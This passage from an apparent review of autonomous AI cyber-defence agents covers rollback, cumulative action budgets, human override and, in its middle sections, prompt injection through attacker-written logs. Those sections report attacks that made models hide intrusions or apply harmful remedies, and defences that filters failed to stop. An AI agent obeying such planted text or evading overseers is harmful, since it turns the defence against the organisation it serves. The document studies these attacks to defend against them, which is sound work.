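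Kang and colleagues would require the organisation to rehearse the rollback for every reversible action, and to suspend the agent's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. Rehearsals are a good way to find broken scripts, but each one tests the rollback only under that day's conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that a capable attacker suppresses logs and races the defenders' repairs, so recovery becomes harder when the damage is greatest.

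### Unknown dependencies

An agent can know which machine it will isolate without knowing what will stop working as a result. *SENTINEL-RL* tests each containment command on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the current network, before running it on the real one. The test could show, for example, that the command would quarantine the only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. Without it, many programs could not find one another.

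Huebscher and McCann described this method for autonomic managers, and it depends just as much on the model here. A twin that copies the network's layout will include the connection to the DNS server, but may omit a payroll program that connects to an old file server once a month. Traffic records would reveal that connection only if they went back far enough, and they might not include a program that runs only during emergencies.

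An owner could treat every machine with unknown dependencies as critical and require approval before the agent isolates it. This protects the service, but on a badly documented network it leaves most machines outside the agent's authority and gives an intruder on one of them more time to act. Alternatively, the agent could start with a partial measure, such as blocking the machine's connections to the internet while leaving internal ones open, and check what stops working. This is better suited to services that fail immediately and visibly than to ones like monthly payroll, where a failure may not show until the next run.

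*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) treats as an open problem how to give agents the power to act without enabling cascading or irreversible failures. The old assumption that engineers can model an action's effects still holds for direct effects, such as which host goes offline, but it holds much less well for the indirect effects that often turn the mistaken isolation of a host into an outage.

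### Permitted actions can add up to an outage

Even if the agent judges each action correctly, the combined effect can be disastrous. Suppose the invented network has 2,000 hosts and produces 100,000 events a day. The decision rule justifies isolating a host for each of the 1,098 daily alerts. If every alert concerns a different host, the agent isolates more than half the network in a day, and 999 of those isolations are mistakes.

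The hourly limit of 100 hosts would not prevent this, because the alerts average only 46 an hour. The number of hosts offline at any time also depends on how quickly staff restore them. It is about 46 if each host is restored after one hour, but about 366, or 18 percent of the network, if restoration takes eight. The figure of €20,000 per mistake would then no longer apply, because it holds only when the rest of the company is working normally and can help the person who has lost a machine.

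*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes some actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". An agent can also cause faults that lead it to take more of these actions. Esposito and colleagues warn that an agent may keep repairing a fault it caused, making the system worse with each repair, and they plan to include checks for such loops.

Several agents can together cause an outage while each stays within its limits. Suppose one agent may isolate machines, another may disable accounts and a third may change firewall rules. During an incident, the first isolates one of two payment servers, the second disables the account that the other server uses, and the third blocks the connection to the backup site. Each change is small and permitted, but together they stop customers from paying. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* makes the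 general point that sub-agents can carry out a composite action that none of them could carry out alone.

Agents may also react to one another without communicating. Boito, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy Loops for Monitoring, Operational Data Analytics, Feedback, and Response*, apply MAPE-K loops to supercomputers and warn that separate planners can interact indirectly and cause instability. For example, a defence agent might throttle a busy web server because the traffic looks like an attack. A performance agent might then detect the slowdown and move the traffic to a second server, where the defence agent would detect a sudden surge and throttle that server too.

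A single planner could avoid this by considering all the changes together, but Boito and colleagues note that central planning scales poorly. A hierarchy is a compromise in which local loops make fast decisions and a higher loop coordinates them, though Boito and colleagues add that dividing control between the levels is not trivial.

### Budgets on cumulative effect

A budget limits the total effect of many actions. Boito and colleagues suggest a simple one for a loop that extends computing jobs that are about to run out of time. To protect other users, operators could cap both the number of extensions for each application and their combined length. With only one of these caps, the loop could still grant a few very long extensions or a great many short ones.

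A defence agent needs two kinds of cap for a similar reason. A cap on how many hosts are offline at once would have exposed the slow restoration in the example above. But an agent could stay under that cap and still make 50 machines useless by disconnecting and reconnecting them every few minutes. A daily cap on isolations would stop this.

Counting hosts treats them all alike, so *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource *r* a weight, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. An agent has a ceiling, β<sub>max</sub>, and a running total of what it has used, β<sub>consumed</sub>. It may act on a resource within its permitted scope only if:

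blast(*r*) ≤ β<sub>max</sub> − β<sub>consumed</sub>

Suppose the ceiling is 0.30, a laptop weighs 0.01, a file server 0.10 and the login server 0.50. The agent can never isolate the login server. After it has isolated 12 laptops and one file server, it has used 0.22 and has 0.08 left. It can isolate eight more laptops, but not a second file server.

The system updates the total before each action, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the amount already used and cannot have a higher ceiling. *Bounded Agents* proves that the set of resources within reach therefore never grows as work passes down a chain of agents. The proof concerns a chain, so it may not cover sub-agents that work side by side. In the example, two of them with separate totals could each use the remaining 0.08 and bring the combined effect to 0.38, so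 they need to draw on one shared total.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) expresses the budget as a financial reserve. It sets a cautious price for each action with side effects by comparing the action with a safe default, and the agent may act only if the remaining reserve covers the price. Otherwise the system substitutes a milder action, escalates the decision or records that it could do neither. Substitution is useful in cyber-defence because an agent that can no longer afford to isolate a server may still be able to slow its traffic. When a worm exhausts the budget, this is better for the owner than a hard stop, although the worm still spreads at a slower rate.

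*A Two-Dimensional Framework* recommends placing budgets inside other limits. The agent runs in a restricted process with limited access to files and the network. Within that process, one cap limits its rate of requests, and another inside it limits its total spending. If one limit misses a dangerous action, another may contain the damage. Each layer also reduces what the agent can do against an intruder, and according to the framework, the central challenge is to find the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job.

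Adding up fixed weights works best when effects are independent. If two database servers hold the same records and each weighs 0.05, isolating both would stop the service but use only 0.10 of the budget. *Bounded Agents* assigns the weights at deployment, so the second server would still weigh 0.05 after the first had gone offline. An owner could instead raise the second server's weight to 1 at that point, if someone had recorded that the two were copies.

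## What if an attacker controls what the agent sees?

A budget limits how much a defence agent can do, but an attacker may still influence which actions the agent takes within it. IBM's server-allocation managers had to handle faults and changing load, which were not attempts to mislead them. A defence agent faces an attacker who chooses what traffic to send, which errors to cause and what any compromised machine reports. In 2003, Chess, Palmer and White called protection against false information mostly unsolved. They did not have to consider language models, which can mistake evidence for instructions.

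### Provoking a permitted response

Attackers have long been able to trigger automatic blocking on purpose, as with the Ponder login rule, even when the policy contains no error. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) write that one of an attacker's main goals is to make the defence act against a harmless machine, so that the organisation causes its own outage. They warn that in a factory, the same mistake could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

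A provoked response can also hide a real intrusion. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), blocking a machine stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defence agent could no longer see what happened there. This was an unintended effect of the test network's design, but an attacker could provoke such a block on purpose.

Better estimates of the false-alarm rate do not remove the problem. In the earlier example, about 9 percent of 1,098 daily alerts were correct, which was enough to justify isolating a host. If an attacker adds 1,000 forged alerts about harmless machines, the share of correct alerts falls to 4.7 percent, just below the 4.8 percent needed to justify isolation. An agent that keeps the old estimate isolates the harmless machines, while one that updates its estimate stops acting on single alerts, including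 the 99 that are real.

### Instructions hidden in evidence

A rule engine treats a log entry as data. If an outsider types an instruction into a username field, the engine only compares the characters with the conditions in its rules. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the log as text in the same context, and it may follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in the log. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

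Security logs are especially exposed because attackers write much of their content. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that servers record the web addresses visitors request and the usernames they try, so an attacker can deliver text to the model without any access to the company's systems. They tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, as an analyst that could only give advice. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack as benign, but false claims of authority did so 68 percent of the time. When the model summarised log entries, text that imitated the log's structure made it leave out the attack or play it down 96 percent of the time. These summaries did not use the label "benign", so a check for that label would have missed them.

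Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. The simulated attacker had no login, but could trigger errors that put a plausible false diagnosis and a harmful remedy into the logs. Across 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the attacker's remedy 90 percent of the time. Conventional injections, which ordered the agent to apply such a remedy, all failed. The agents often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer. These agents repaired systems rather than defending networks, but Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer to automated security centres, which process the same kinds of data.

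Models vary widely in how well they resist planted commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and ran 160 trials on each of eight models, intercepting every command the models issued before it could take effect. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet did issue other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of trials, but it issued none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

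Telling the agents to investigate without making repairs cut the rate of copied commands to below 2 percent for every model except Llama, which still copied them 30 percent of the time. This is a good precaution for an agent that only writes reports, but a containment agent has to make changes.

### An authorised action can still serve the attacker

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in 2026. The report calls a trusted agent a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights manipulates it into using its own rights. In one scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs.

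A defence agent can make the same mistake without a request. For example, an attacker could make a healthy payment server look infected. The table compares the checks on the agent's response in this case and in a real ransomware attack.

| Check | Real ransomware | Forged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent's login isolate machines? | Yes | Yes |
| Is isolation in the action catalogue? | Yes | Yes |
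| Is the server inside the operating domain? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there enough budget left? | Yes | Yes |
| Does any of the evidence come from a source the attacker cannot write to? | Yes | No |

Only the last check distinguishes the two cases. It requires provenance, which is a record of where each piece of information came from.

Koutidis and colleagues built a system without such a check. Its language model chooses from six kinds of action, and ordinary code fills in the commands and validates the parameters, so planted text cannot introduce a new command. The validator can reject a malformed network address, but it cannot distinguish an attacker's well-formed address from a customer's. Koutidis and colleagues therefore overstate its protection when they credit it with blocking actions against harmless targets.

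Programmers can track provenance by attaching labels to data. In Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the label U marks untrusted data and S marks secrets. When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, the result carries the labels of both:

label(result) = label(*x*) ∪ label(*y*)

If an agent combines a trusted, unlabelled reading from a network switch with a web-log username labelled U (untrusted), its conclusion is also labelled U. A check in front of the effector can then refuse commands that depend on untrusted data.

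Forbidding a defence agent to act on any untrusted evidence would disable it, because most evidence about an intruder includes something the intruder produced. A more practical rule would let the agent start an investigation on untrusted evidence, but require support from a source the attacker doesn't control before it isolates anything.

### Authenticated and independent sources

Authenticating every source, as CyberLLM does, doesn't stop an attacker from putting text in the logs. A digital signature can prove that a log came from the company's web server and wasn't altered on the way, but the server will also sign a log that contains whatever username an attacker typed. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend recording where each field came from rather than trusting or distrusting the whole log. They would also forbid a model to recommend inaction without explicit supporting evidence that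 software can check, which makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate the agent into not responding.

Corroboration means requiring more than one source to agree. Kang and colleagues, for example, ask for two independent signs of ransomware. If two sensors each give a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. But an attacker who controls both can make them wrong at will. Two log files on the same machine offer little protection, since an intruder with full control of the machine can rewrite both.

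The number of sensors that must agree also affects how easily an attacker can prevent a response. The table assumes that there are three sensors and that any the attacker doesn't control always report correctly.

| Sensors that must agree | Sensors an attacker needs to provoke isolation | Sensors an attacker needs to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

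Requiring all three sensors to agree makes it hard for an attacker to trigger a false isolation, but it also lets an intruder avoid isolation by silencing one sensor. The owner can choose a different rule for each machine, such as requiring all three sensors for a payment server, whose isolation stops the business, and only one for a laptop. No setting works if the attacker controls every sensor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for C-MADF, whose guarantees assume that at least one data source remains trustworthy.

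### Filtering and masking outside text

Some owners try to detect planted instructions before the model reads them. Koutidis and colleagues put a filter based on a language model in front of a model working as a security analyst. With the filter, the system caught 94.5 percent of 200 hostile inputs, up from 25 percent, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The researchers concluded that their system should run with human approval or a delay.

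Filters did much worse in other tests. Those that inspected Shah's logs caught at most one of 32 planted texts, although they recognised the same texts outside a log. Two of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed every false diagnosis, and the third caught 15 percent. Koutidis and colleagues took most of their hostile inputs from public collections of harmful requests. These were probably easier to catch because they look suspicious in a log, whereas a false diagnosis looks like ordinary technical advice.

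Simpler defences help only in part. Pandey and Bhujang reduced the average success rate of their attacks from 26.6 to 11.8 percent by marking log fields as untrusted and limiting the model to fixed answers. But when the model had to classify entries, attacks that falsely claimed authority succeeded 15 percent of the time with marking alone and 33 percent with both defences.

Masking removes the outside text. Pasquini and colleagues sent marked test strings to an application's public pages, found where the strings appeared in its logs, and wrote templates for those entries. When the agent requests a log, software replaces each untrusted value with a name such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors. Masking stopped every attack in their tests. In 36 runs without an attack, the agent succeeded 17 times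 with masking and 18 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is the best result for any of these defences, but it may not carry over fully to security work. A defender may need the exact text of a hostile request to recognise the attack, while someone repairing a server rarely needs to know what a visitor typed. An ordinary detector could inspect the raw text and pass the agent only a verdict, such as "database attack, high confidence". Masking also doesn't remove responses that an attacker provokes, so forty forged errors from User#12 still count as forty errors.

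### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets a model process untrusted text without giving that text control over the agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a program that specifies which tools to call and under what conditions.
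2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a summary. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the owner's security policies.

Suppose the program isolates a machine if a log shows ransomware on it. Text in the log cannot add a step that deletes the backups, because the program has no such step. But it can make the quarantined model report ransomware where there is none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, meaning that untrusted data selects among the paths already in the program. The text can also make the model report the wrong machine. CaMeL protects well against new instructions, but its protection against provoked responses depends on the policies that the interpreter checks.

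Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that individually protected agents may not be safe when they work together. If one agent summarises a hostile log and sends the summary to a second agent as a request, the second agent's privileged model treats the attacker's text as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps any value derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

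The researchers tested five models on office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The stronger models were less vulnerable without CaMeL, with attacks succeeding 1.5 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that an attacker who adapts might do better.

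CaMeL made agents considerably less useful, lowering the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. One reason is that the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. Planning ahead is harder in incident response, because each finding affects what to investigate next. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that such defences extend easily to work this open-ended.

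These tests used no security policies. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Their own agent, with its checks on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also used a computer to prove that the software running the agent tracks labels correctly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by using temporal logic to verify an agent's program before it runs.

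In the two successful attacks, the user had told the agent to act on a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent explicitly marked the contents as trusted, which it had to do to complete the task. An owner who tells a network-defence agent to act on alerts gives it much the same task, and tracking where an alert came from cannot determine whether it is true.

### Limits on what one kind of evidence can trigger

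If evidence may be false, the owner can limit how much the agent does in response to it. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and require a wait before the same rule can act on the same target again. But if a single cap covers all actions, an attacker who provokes 100 isolations uses up an hourly limit of 100 and leaves the agent unable to act on the real intrusion.

Setting a separate limit for each kind of evidence reduces this problem. For example, an agent allowed 100 isolations an hour might use at most 10 in response to failed logins and keep the other 90 for reports confirmed by two independent sensors. An attacker who forges failed logins could then use up only the 10. However, the agent would also respond less strongly to a real attack that shows up only as failed logins.

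Milder responses help here too. If the agent slows down login attempts instead of disabling the account, for example, its user can still log in. Automatic expiry would limit the harm from a provoked block, but *BlueSTAR* points out that lifting a restriction too early lets an intruder return with a stolen password, and that the password can still work after every visible trace of the theft is gone.

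### The agent as a target

An attacker who takes over the agent does not need to forge evidence. Policies were already a target in autonomic systems, and a language-model agent also has instructions, tools and stored memories that an attacker could change. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's broad access to contracts and payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes.

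The guidance recommends checking cryptographically that nobody has altered the agent's task definition, signing authorised commands, and attesting that the agent is running unmodified code. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, provenance labels and hashes instead of the full content of long runs, which is expensive to keep. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a record, and it no longer matches if someone edits the record. The hashes need to be on a system that neither the agent nor the machines it defends can change, or an intruder could replace them too.

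An agent misled by planted text will still pass attestation, because its code has not changed, and its commands will carry valid signatures. To catch such an agent, somebody has to compare its reports with what happened on the network. The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems for this. They need their own sources of data, because a monitor that reads the same forged log as the agent will probably reach the same conclusion.

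## Can a human still override the agent in time?

A human overrides a defence agent by stopping, reversing or taking over something it has begun. A reliable override would make up for weaknesses in many of the other limits. For example, an attacker who misleads the agent gains little if a person notices the mistake and corrects it quickly. Autonomic managers were designed with an override, and most of them worked slowly enough for people to use it.

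### IBM's manual manager

In March 2006, IBM applied for a patent on a way for people and autonomic managers to manage a system together. *Sharing System Management Responsibility with an Autonomic Manager* (Britton, Butler and colleagues, 2007) describes a manual manager, a person at a console with the same sensors and effectors as the autonomic manager. Ideally, the managed element cannot distinguish between the two. Either can therefore do any step of the MAPE-K loop.

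In one of their examples, a program monitors a server and reports symptoms, a person analyses them and writes a change plan, and another program executes the plan. In another, the autonomic manager runs the whole loop while an administrator watches its plans and their results. The administrator can take back part of the work, such as interpreting events that need human pattern matching, or require the manager to submit plans for approval. The administrator can also disable all or part of the manager for selected elements. In the migration case, staff could have removed the application server from the agent's control for the night and left the agent in charge of everything else.

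The patent application describes a design but reports no trials of it. The design also depends on the autonomic manager producing a complete change plan before executing it, so that a person can read and approve the plan. Many learned agents produce no such plan. A language-model agent with a command line, for example, may choose each command only after seeing the result of the last one.

Sharing the effectors can also cause trouble in an emergency. If a person reconnects a server that the agent has isolated, the agent may flag it as suspicious and isolate it again, so the person has to disable the agent first.

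### Does the agent have to obey?

In White and colleagues' 2004 architecture, an administrator could pause or shut down a component through a "lifecycle" interface. But a component had to refuse requests that broke its policies, so whoever issued a directive could "expect, but not assume" that it would comply. The architecture also forbade changing a component's internals, so nobody could get around a refusal that way.

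In autonomic computing, an engineer could work out from a component's policies which orders it would refuse. A learned agent's response to a stop order comes from its training, so testers can only measure how often it complies. Its owner therefore needs an override that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Staff could revoke the agent's credentials or set the enforcement point to block all its commands. IBM's manual manager was weaker in this respect because staff had to take back control through an interface on the autonomic manager itself.

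Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting an agent, which helps if an intruder has disabled one of them. An intruder could also use any of these channels to switch off the defence, so each needs strong authentication.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about oversight usually distinguish three modes. The main practical difference between them is what happens when nobody responds.

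| Mode | What the person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | The agent waits while any intrusion continues |
| Human on the loop | Watches the agent and can stop or reverse its actions | The action goes ahead, right or wrong |
| Human out of the loop | Sets limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards | The action goes ahead, as planned |

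Usage varies, however. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists agents that only make suggestions, agents that need a person's approval for each step, and agents that act alone, then gives the three labels in the same order. On that reading, a person who approves every step is "on" the loop. According to Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, Vodafone's chief information security officer (CISO), Emma Smith, uses "on the loop" for people who don't review everything. A company that promises a human on the loop should therefore specify whether its agent waits for approval.

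### The probability of a timely override

Being on the loop is useful only if the person can intervene in time. Kang and colleagues turn this into a quantity that an auditor can estimate, the intervention probability:

*P*<sub>int</sub>(*s*, *t*) = Pr(qualified override within τ<sub>O</sub> | *s*, *t*)

Here *s* is the agent's control state, such as advisory or reversible automated, *t* is the time, and τ<sub>O</sub> is the longest acceptable delay. The organisation estimates the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channels were working, and whether somebody was on call.

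The probability that a human can override the agent in time depends on when the attack happens. Suppose it is 95 percent during the 50 hours a week when the security team is at work, and 40 percent during the other 118. The weekly average is 56 percent, but an attacker can choose to strike at three on a Sunday morning, so the owner should plan for 40 percent.

A high probability also doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise a mistake. In Kang and colleagues' analysis of the migration case, the organisation passes the checks on override speed and rollback, yet the isolation still disrupts a service that customers use, because someone first has to realise that the agent is wrong. In their account-revocation scenario, the case reaches a person only after the agent has revoked every credential, so human approval can no longer prevent the revocations.

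### Can people review actions fast enough?

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes ten hours, which is longer than a normal shift. If one analyst is on duty at all times, reviews take up only 25 minutes of each hour, and if proposals arrive at random, each waits about a minute on average before its review starts.

But attacks produce proposals in bursts. If 40 arrive at once and each takes three minutes to review, one analyst needs two hours to review them all and five analysts need 24 minutes. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the security researcher MalwareTech, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or higher privileges. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, in which five analysts could just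 finish all 40 reviews but one analyst would finish only nine. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which is too short for even one review, however many analysts are available.

A language model might also have been too slow. MalwareTech estimates that current models would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process attack data as long as the article. In the *PocketAgents* experiments, successful agents blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after receiving their first prompt. A fixed rule that fires immediately may be the only automatic response quick enough for the fastest attacks.

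The evidence on how quickly humans respond is much weaker than the evidence on how quickly attackers move. MalwareTech writes that it can take days to get from an alert to a completed repair, but gives no measured distribution. In many organisations, the team that detects an intrusion has no authority to contain it and must wait while other departments discuss what to do. If that discussion takes 30 minutes, an average attacker escapes even when detection is instant. Letting the analyst on duty isolate a machine could therefore save more time than giving them a faster AI system for sorting alerts.

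Stopping a defence agent may be slow too, and an agent that isolates one machine a minute could disconnect 60 in an hour. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 32 percent of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, and 56 percent did not know how long it would take (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 percent had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. These answers cover AI systems of every kind and are respondents' beliefs, not measured times.

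### Should a person approve every action?

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that a human must weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because defenders work on live systems and often cannot tell whether an action has succeeded. Martin reports that Chismon starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Chismon adds that if a defensive mistake shuts down a company's IT, some directors will consider the shutdown about as bad as a successful attack, though they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

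This is a strong argument for keeping human judgement over actions such as revoking every account. It is weaker for isolating one laptop, where a mistake does little harm and a delay can do much more. A manager can also be accountable for the limits on an agent without having considered each action it takes within them.

Advocates of more autonomy say human approval is too slow. Witts reports that Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, called it "just too slow when you have an agentic attack" at a security conference in March 2026. DeSousa said breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. The latter figure is much closer to CrowdStrike's fastest case than to its average. Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* for taking AI "off the leash", and in another column calls for a response "without a human in the loop". Google Cloud and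 Aubley's company, Sevii, sell security products, so they benefit if customers accept this view.

Not everyone who holds this view is a vendor, though. Smith pointed out that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's CISO, described a narrower exception, saying the company removes the human only where it is "100%" certain that a pattern is harmful. This is more defensible than removing people everywhere, but the company could be certain about a pattern and still be wrong about its cause. The mass renaming in the migration case, for example, would have closely matched a ransomware pattern.

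The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece on warfare, points out that, as a matter of logic, a cycle in which a human decides can run only at human speed. This doesn't settle how fast the cycle needs to be. MalwareTech rejects the premise that AI has made attacks too fast for existing defences. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, and breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT. On this view, companies should make it harder for an intruder to move around, for instance by not using powerful accounts to log in to ordinary machines. These measures work at any attack speed and cannot isolate the wrong server, although they can disrupt work in other ways.

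MalwareTech also wrote in September 2026 that attacks automated with AI were extremely rare. That may already be out of date, because the NCSC has since published advice on attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks". The title of that advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, suggests that basic hardening is still useful against them.

Most buyers seem closer to Chismon's view than to the vendors'. *How to Evaluate AI Vendors*, by the security company Darktrace, cites the company's own survey, in which 14 percent of security professionals let AI act without human approval and 74 percent were limiting its autonomy until they could get better explanations of its decisions.

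### Escalating only some decisions

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose a compromise. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system has to act faster than people can judge or authorise the action. An electricity grid, for example, may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. Their agent may act alone inside an "autonomy envelope" that lists permitted actions, forbidden targets, time limits and safe states to fall back on. It must escalate the decision and restrict its own actions if:

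*t* > *T* or confidence < τ<sub>C</sub> or risk > τ<sub>R</sub> or externality > τ<sub>X</sub>

Here *t* appears to be the time the agent has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on other organisations. The other symbols are limits that operators and regulators would set. An agent that crosses a limit either requests authorisation or continues with reduced authority.

The rule could cut daily review time from ten hours to about three and a half. This assumes that each condition applies to 10 percent of the 200 daily proposals, independently of the others, so that about 69 proposals reach a person. These proposals would be harder than average, however, so three minutes might no longer be enough for each.

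Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring both needless and missed escalations. Missed escalations are more dangerous, because an agent that is wrong may also be confident. During the migration, the renaming would probably have produced a high confidence score, so only the limits on risk or externality could have stopped the agent. An attacker who forges convincing evidence also gets past the confidence check.

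Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, also use disagreement between agents. If one agent attributes an unusual login to a business trip and another to a stolen password, their system can gather more evidence, defer the decision or pass it to an analyst. The system reduced false alarms on two standard datasets of network traffic, but tests on datasets don't cover cases where the analyst is asleep or busy with another incident.

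### What supervision does to the supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a person supervising a machine may struggle to take over from it. Skills deteriorate without use, and operators of an automated plant get little practice. Yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

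Security analysts face the same problem. Someone who has spent two years approving an agent's proposals may have conducted few investigations, but to override the agent they must recognise that its plausible account of an incident is wrong. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The manual manager would suit this well, since staff could regularly analyse some incidents themselves while the agent handled the rest.

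Approving many actions also causes approval fatigue, in which people stop examining what they approve. Suppose 196 of an agent's 200 daily proposals are correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 98 percent of the time and save ten hours, but will let through all four mistakes. More accurate agents make the problem worse, because a reviewer who finds one mistake a month has even less reason to look.

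There is little direct evidence from security teams. Smith warned that people could end up with the boring task of checking off AI actions, and SANS, a security training organisation, quotes Allen Westley as saying that "visible approval is not always meaningful authority". There is better data on a related habit in medicine. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of the warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

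An organisation can test its own reviewers by occasionally adding proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. It can also give them better information. Kang and colleagues propose showing each reviewer the affected assets, the agent's uncertainty, the likely consequences and whether a rollback is available. They don't count a dashboard as oversight unless a qualified person can understand the action and override it within the time limit.

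### When nobody can be reached

Sometimes no human can supervise the agent. In 2018, Kott, Théron and colleagues designed a reference agent for a NATO research group in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*. The agent would defend computers in military equipment, such as a vehicle, in places where an enemy may have jammed or infiltrated the communications. A human controller can observe and direct the agent when there is a connection, but the agent has to act on its own when there isn't one. To limit the damage, it may take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it runs and only under rules of engagement that people have set in advance.

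A civilian company can face a similar situation if an intruder disables the login or messaging system that its analysts use. If the agent stops acting whenever it loses contact with them, the intruder can switch off the defence by cutting the connection, but if it gains extra authority, the intruder can use the same method to trigger more drastic responses. A safer policy is to allow the agent a small, fixed set of actions with or without contact, such as isolating single machines, and to require approval for everything else. The time limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose would also help, since the agent's authority would expire unless a person renewed it, although a long outage would eventually leave the network undefended.

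### Stopping an agent does not undo its actions

The NCSC advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that can "pull the plug" on an agent, as CIR Magazine reports. This prevents further actions, but any server the agent has isolated stays isolated, and any account it has frozen stays frozen. Kang and colleagues therefore treat halting and rollback as separate requirements, each with its own tests. Halting may even slow recovery if only the agent has the permissions or records needed to reverse its changes, so a person should have both as well.

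Stopping at the wrong moment can also leave the system worse off than finishing or never starting. In an invented example, an intruder steals a password that a shop's ordering programs share and uses it to open a session on the database. The programs log in again for every order. The agent plans to change the password, give the new one to the programs, and then end every session opened with the old one.

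| Last step completed | Can customers order? | Is the intruder still inside? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Change the password | No | Yes |
| Give the programs the new password | Yes | Yes |
| End the old sessions | Yes | No |

An analyst who sees the orders suddenly fail might understandably think the agent has made a mistake and halt it after its first step. The shop then can't trade, and the intruder still has access. Completing the plan would fix both problems, and restoring the old password would at least let customers order again.

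Containment can look complete when it is not. MalwareTech describes security teams that wipe an infected machine without realising that the attacker has already moved to another. If the teams leave the stolen passwords active, perhaps because changing them would disrupt other services, the attacker can use those passwords to return.
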